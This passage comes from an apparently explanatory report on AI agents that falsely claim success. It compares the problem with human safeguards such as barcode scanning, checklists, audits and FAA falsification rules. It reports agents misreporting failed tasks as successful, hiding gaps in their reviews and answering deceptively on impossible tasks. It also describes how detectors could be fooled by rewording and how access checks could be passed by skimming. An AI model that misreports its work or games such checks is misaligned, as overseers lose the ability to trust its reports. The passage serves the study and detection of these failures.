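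Advani also reports that judges scored at most 0.54 on AppWorld, a test in which agents carry out personal tasks in simulated apps. This score is weak evidence about the judges' ability, because every run in that comparison had failed and the score measured whether judges ranked false successes above honest failures. A perfect judge of completion would have rated every run a failure and scored 0.5.

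Advani's much simpler detectors did better on the customer-service data. They count words and pairs of words, give more weight to rarer ones, and learn from labelled examples which patterns accompany false success. They scored about 0.83 on tasks they weren't trained on. The next table shows the results if a company can review only the most suspicious runs.

| Runs flagged | False successes found by detector | Detector's flags that were correct | False successes found by best judge |
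|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% | 6% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% | 13% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% | 25% |

The comparison is not quite fair to the judge, because false successes made up about 45 per cent of its sample but only about 7 per cent of the detector's. These shares are calculated from the results at the 10 per cent level, by multiplying the share of runs flagged by the share of flags that were correct (58 per cent for the judge) and dividing by the share of false successes found. Even a perfect judge that flagged a tenth of the runs could have found only 22 per cent of the false successes in the judge's sample.

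Even after this adjustment, the judge performs poorly. In a sample like the detector's, it would find roughly 15 per cent of the false successes, and only about one in ten of its flags would be correct.

The detectors are weak in a different way, because they respond to the wording of a transcript and do not check for the missing refund. A detector trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored only 0.66 to 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new area raised one detector's score to between 0.79 and 0.83. In a preliminary test, Advani rewrote the closing messages of honest failures in a confident style, which changed the verdicts of both detectors and judges in 20 to 25 per cent of cases. A developer who trained agents to satisfy such a detector might only teach them to word their false reports differently.

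Advani identified false success from phrases in the closing message, so the detectors might simply rely on those phrases. To test this, Advani trained a detector on transcripts without that message. On a random selection of runs, it scored 0.924, compared with 0.932 for a detector trained on full transcripts. Advani recommends using the detectors to choose which runs to review, and checking the system's state directly where more is at stake.

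### Proof that someone was there

Night watchmen used to carry clocks that recorded when they turned a key fixed at each point on their round. A watchman could not leave a complete record without walking the route, although he could walk it without looking at anything. Hospitals apply the same idea by having nurses scan barcodes on a medicine and on the patient's wristband.

*Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning* reports that a hospital's error rate fell from 19.5 to 15.8 per cent after it introduced scanning together with automated dispensing of single doses. The rate of potentially harmful errors fell from 3.0 to 0.3 per cent, and all those that remained involved medicine that nobody had scanned. The study had no comparison group, so the dispensing system or something else may account for part of the improvement.

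Nurses often found ways around the scanners. Today's Hospitalist's *study finds big gaps in barcode safety* describes research by Koppel and colleagues, who analysed nearly 308,000 administrations of medicine. They identified 31 causes of workarounds, including unreadable labels and failing batteries. Some nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes to computer carts because scanning the copies was quicker than scanning wristbands. The computer could then record a scan of the right patient even if the nurse gave the medicine to someone else.

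*Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals* reports that the odds of a workaround were 5.61 times as high when a nurse had six or more patients as when she had five or fewer. If nurses with five or fewer patients used a workaround for 20 per cent of doses, those with six or more would use one for about 58 per cent. Requiring proof of presence does not give nurses more time, so a busy nurse may fake a scan instead of a signature.

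Recording the work is harder to get around. For *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (2025), Møller, Sørensen and colleagues watched video with sound from 45 operations in Copenhagen. Staff addressed 47 per cent of the checklist items aloud at the right time, but the medical records showed 89 per cent as complete. Staff may have checked some of the missing items silently. They had agreed to be recorded, so knowing about the recording did not ensure that they went through the list. Recording can still affect behaviour. In *Audio-video recording during laparoscopic surgery reduces irrelevant conversation between surgeons*, surgeons spent less time on unrelated talk when a microphone was on.

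An agent's transcript contains much of this proof, because software records each tool call as it happens. A program could compare the files in the folder with those the agent requested and print "9 of 12 files opened" above the final report. The user would then see that three files were not opened, whatever the agent wrote. Smyth and colleagues cite research on ledgers that match each of an agent's claims with the action that supports it. They also note that earlier studies of widely used coding programs measured ability and cost, but not whether agents reviewed as much as they said.

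Such a program would also have to include the records of any helper agents, because the main agent may pass on their claims without checking them.

As in OverclaimBench, an agent could pass the program's check with a search that returns one line from every file, much as a barcode on a cart can pass a scanner's check. The program could require each file's full text to appear in the transcript, but the agent might still ignore that text. The problem would get worse if a developer used the program as a grader, because training would then reward the easiest way to pass.

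### Spot audits

A hospital that cannot record every operation can observe a few. *Reality check of using the surgical safety checklist* (Sendlhofer, Lumenta and colleagues, 2018) describes audits at a university hospital in Graz, Austria. Independent observers watched staff use the checklist at all three stages, rated how well they used it, and wrote a report with suggested improvements after each audit day. *A quality improvement initiative using peer audit and feedback to improve compliance* (Fridrich, Imhof and colleagues, 2022) studies audits in which colleagues observe one another and give feedback immediately.

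Audits may well improve compliance, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the changes made alongside them. Brown and colleagues' project in Adelaide, for example, also changed the form and coached staff. In any case, auditors must inspect the work itself as well as the paperwork.

Random audits are good at revealing a common problem. If 20 per cent of an agent's reports are false, the chance that *n* random checks will find at least one is:

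1 − 0.8ⁿ

If 20 per cent of reports are false, five checks find at least one false report 67 per cent of the time, and ten checks do so 89 per cent of the time. If only 1 per cent are false, ten checks find one about 10 per cent of the time, and it takes 230 checks to reach a 90 per cent chance.

Finding one false report does not correct the others. If an agent writes 1,000 reports and 200 are false, checking ten at random will catch two on average. With human workers, fear of an audit may prevent some of the other false reports. An agent normally does not remember earlier audits when it starts a new task, so any such effect would have to come from its instructions or from later training.

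Audit results apply more widely to agents than to people. Ten checks on one mechanic reveal little about his colleagues, but copies of the same model with the same instructions should have similar rates of false reports on similar work. Ten checks on a few copies are therefore informative about thousands of others, until the developer changes the model or the user changes the kind of task.

A company therefore has little reason to check only a sample of reports when checking takes little effort. It can have software compare every final report with its transcript and save people's time for checking outcomes. Some of those human checks should still be random, because people who examine only the reports that a detector flags won't learn what it misses.

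### Penalties for false entries

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, introduced its first rule against falsification in 1965. Its *Falsification, Reproduction, Alteration, Omission, or Incorrect Statements* (2025) combined its separate bans, including the one on false maintenance records, into a single set of rules that took effect on November 3, 2025. Nobody may make a fraudulent or intentionally false statement in a record that the aviation rules require, or knowingly leave out a material fact. A mechanic who does so can lose their licence or face a civil penalty.

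It is unclear how many false entries the risk to engineers' licences prevents. Many of the Australian engineers whom Hobbs and Williamson surveyed admitted to signing off tasks early despite that risk.

The ban would also be hard to apply to an agent. According to AviationPros' *Brett Levanto Explains the FAA's New Rules on Falsification*, the criteria for intentional falsification include knowing that the statement is false and intending to deceive. Researchers can seldom establish either for an agent, and an agent has no licence or money to lose.

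Penalties for false records can still affect the people and companies that use agents. A mechanic who submitted an agent's entry knowing it to be false would presumably break the FAA's rule against intentionally false entries, while one who believed the entry probably would not. But the FAA can also withdraw an approval or certificate if an incorrect statement was material to it, even when nobody meant to deceive. A repair company that relied on agents for its records would therefore have a reason to check those records. The penalty could reduce false reports through these checks, even if it had no effect on the agent.

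### Fewer checks and better forms

*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies. Nurses skipped double-checks when they were busy or interrupted, when no colleague was available, and when they thought the check unnecessary. The review recommends keeping the requirement for higher-risk situations and giving nurses the staff and time to meet it.

The Sydney observations offer some support. When double-checking was optional, nurses did it for 416 of 1,577 doses. They made 29 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 37 per 100 without. Less experienced nurses were more likely to ask for one, so nurses may have sought help when they felt unsure. More careful nurses may also have asked for more checks, in which case the check itself explains less of the difference in errors.

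Agents do not resent pointless checks, so removing some will not improve how they treat the rest. Shorter jobs leave less unfinished work to misreport. But when Smyth and colleagues required agents to share reviews with helpers, more reviews were complete, while the agents became less likely to admit the remaining gaps. Agents also misreport easy work. On AppWorld, 88 per cent of failures on the easiest tasks were false successes, compared with 70 per cent on the hardest. Agents presumably failed the easy tasks less often, so a user might still receive fewer false reports about them.

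The form agents use to report their results may matter more. Each AppWorld agent could record its result as "success" or "fail", but two of the four agent designs always wrote "success" when they finished. Advani excluded those designs because their entries contained no information. In tests by Guo and colleagues, giving agents a field for unfinished work and telling them to report problems reduced hidden failures. A company can do the same, but it should also check that its agents use the field.

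### Rewards for admitting failure

Penalties for false statements can also discourage people from reporting honestly. The FAA proposed banning incorrect statements even when they were unintentional, but dropped the ban after industry groups objected that it would punish honest mistakes and make people reluctant to report safety problems. Hospitals face a similar difficulty. *Implementation of audiovisual recording in the operating room*, a survey in France, describes a culture of secrecy about what goes wrong in surgery and notes that staff underuse the systems for reporting it. These examples show why it could help to protect people who admit gaps, but they don't measure the effect of doing so.

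Promising not to dismiss an agent would have no effect, since agents do not fear dismissal. Developers can do something similar during training by rewarding honest admissions, as OpenAI did when it gave GPT-5's reasoning model impossible tasks. Some were coding tasks that needed a network connection or hardware the model did not have. In other tasks, OpenAI disabled the tools or made them return errors.

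| Test | o3 | GPT-5's reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses on coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive responses with broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Declined to answer when it should have | 44% | 53% |

The improvement on coding and browsing was large, and deception fell for 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle in the coding tasks. But those tests closely resembled the training, and the two models also differed in other ways. On AbstentionBench (last row), an outside test of questions that have no proper answer, the improvement was only nine percentage points. This suggests that what the model learned carried over less well to unfamiliar situations, although the tests are too different to compare directly.

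This training also requires a grader that can identify impossible tasks. OpenAI knew which tasks were impossible because it had created the obstacles. In ordinary work, a grader that rewarded every admission of failure could teach an agent to falsely report that difficult tasks are impossible.

Later models continued to mislead users in some ways. OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.4 Thinking* repeated the GPT-5 tests and added two behaviours that the company had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking and classed as deceptive. The model had asked users for unnecessary confirmations and used a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. Smyth and colleagues report that the GPT-5.6 card listed "overclaiming success" among the model's faults in coding work. In their own tests, GPT-5.6 models rarely admitted that their reviews were incomplete.

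One possible reason is that those reviews were feasible. A model trained to say "this cannot be done" may not have learned to say "I stopped early". If so, developers should also reward accurate reports on long tasks that the agent could have finished. Their graders would need the transcript to check the reports.

### Reading the state directly

The fix for a misleading valve light was to connect it to a sensor on the valve. A tool for agents can similarly look up the result of each command. After a refund request, for example, it could check the customer's account and return "refund recorded" or "no refund found" instead of "request accepted".

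The most suggestive evidence for independent checking comes from Advani's three areas of customer service. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent could change the records. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could also act and check the result, so a customer whose phone still had no signal could presumably say so before the agent declared the problem solved.

| Area | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
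|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The last three columns are shares of failures. False success occurred in about 10 per cent of all airline and retail runs and 0.4 per cent of all telecom runs.

Advani warns against concluding that the customer's checks caused the difference, because only one area, telecom, allowed them and it produced just 15 false successes. Telecom tasks also involved different work, such as fixing devices, and agents completed 89 per cent of them, compared with 78 per cent in the other two areas. A better test would use the same telecom tasks with and without a customer who could check.

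Letting an agent think for longer does not replace checking. Among failed tasks, the share that the agent reported as successful ranged from 13 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 79 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason before it answers. When the Qwen model falsely reported success, its written reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked, rather than checks of whether it had.

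Giving agents access to the true state is not enough to prevent false reports. In 1,425 of the 1,879 AppWorld failures that Advani analysed (76 per cent), the agent falsely reported success. In a typical case, it looked up information several times, changed nothing and reported success. The robot agents studied by Shaji and colleagues also made false reports, even though their tools returned messages about failed actions.

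It is therefore safer for separate software to make the comparison and refuse to mark a job complete until the state is right. A simple version could reject an agent's claim to have bought something if the transcript contains no order. It would miss an order for the wrong item unless it also compared the order with the user's request.

This works best when somebody can specify the correct result in advance. A company can check whether a refund is in the account, but no database shows whether a program is safe to release. Reading is even harder to check, because a folder of contracts looks the same whether or not anyone has read it. The transcript shows which contracts the agent opened. To find out whether it used what it read, a company could plant a known error in one of them, as Smyth and colleagues did with their files, and see whether the agent reports it.
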